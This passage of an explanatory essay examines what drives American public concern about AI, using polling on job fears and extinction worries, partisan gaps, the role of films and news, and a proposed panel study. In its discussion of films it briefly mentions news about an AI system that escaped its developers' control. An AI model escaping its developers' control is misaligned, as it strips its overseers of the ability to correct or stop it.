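Workers' fear for their own jobs grew well before the September stories. In trend data from Quinnipiac University (2026), the share of employed Americans concerned that AI may make their job obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar rise of seven points in a year, to 27%. The counts of news coverage stop in October 2024, so they cannot show whether stories about job losses increased first.

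Different fears can also move in opposite directions. In the months after March 2025, when concern about extinction was rising, YouGov found that fewer people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry. A general mood about technology would not easily explain both changes.

**Films.** Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. When he talked about robots killing everybody, he mentioned *The Terminator* and said that "people relate to that". The film may determine what people picture when they read about an AI system that escaped its developers' control, but it is four decades old and can't explain why concern rises in a particular month.

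YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives perhaps the best evidence that national news coverage doesn't fully explain public concern. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had the same resignations and open letters to react to. Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents.

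The two groups also read different outlets, but this does not obviously explain the gap, because right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-wing ones in the articles from 2022 to 2024. If mentions alone produced concern, conservatives should have become at least as worried as liberals. But the tone of those mentions may have differed, and the balance of coverage may have changed since.

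Social video and AI summaries are difficult to separate from the news because they often draw on reporters' work. Someone who watches a clip about Coxon, or asks a chatbot for the day's headlines, may tell a pollster that she doesn't follow the news. The survey would then count her as unexposed, and if what she saw had made her more worried, it would underestimate journalism's effect.

### Following the same people

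A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could separate some of these influences. Suppose researchers had asked people in August, September and November how worried they were about several AI risks and which news they had followed. If people who started following AI news in September were more worried by November than others who had been equally worried in August, that would be evidence that the news raised concern. If the people most worried in August were the ones who started following the news, concern would be leading people to follow the news instead. Asking about each risk separately would also help, since a person may want AI to read medical scans but object to its use in surveillance.

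Little existing research is designed to connect public concern with news coverage. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while 3.2% analysed news media. The trends in this section come from comparing the results of whole samples, so they cannot show who changed their minds or what those people had read.

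Some of the data for a better study may already exist. Pew, Gallup and Ipsos all draw on standing panels, and some members probably answered questions about AI both before and after September 2026. Linking their answers would cost far less than starting a new study, although it would not reveal news habits that the pollsters did not ask about at the time.
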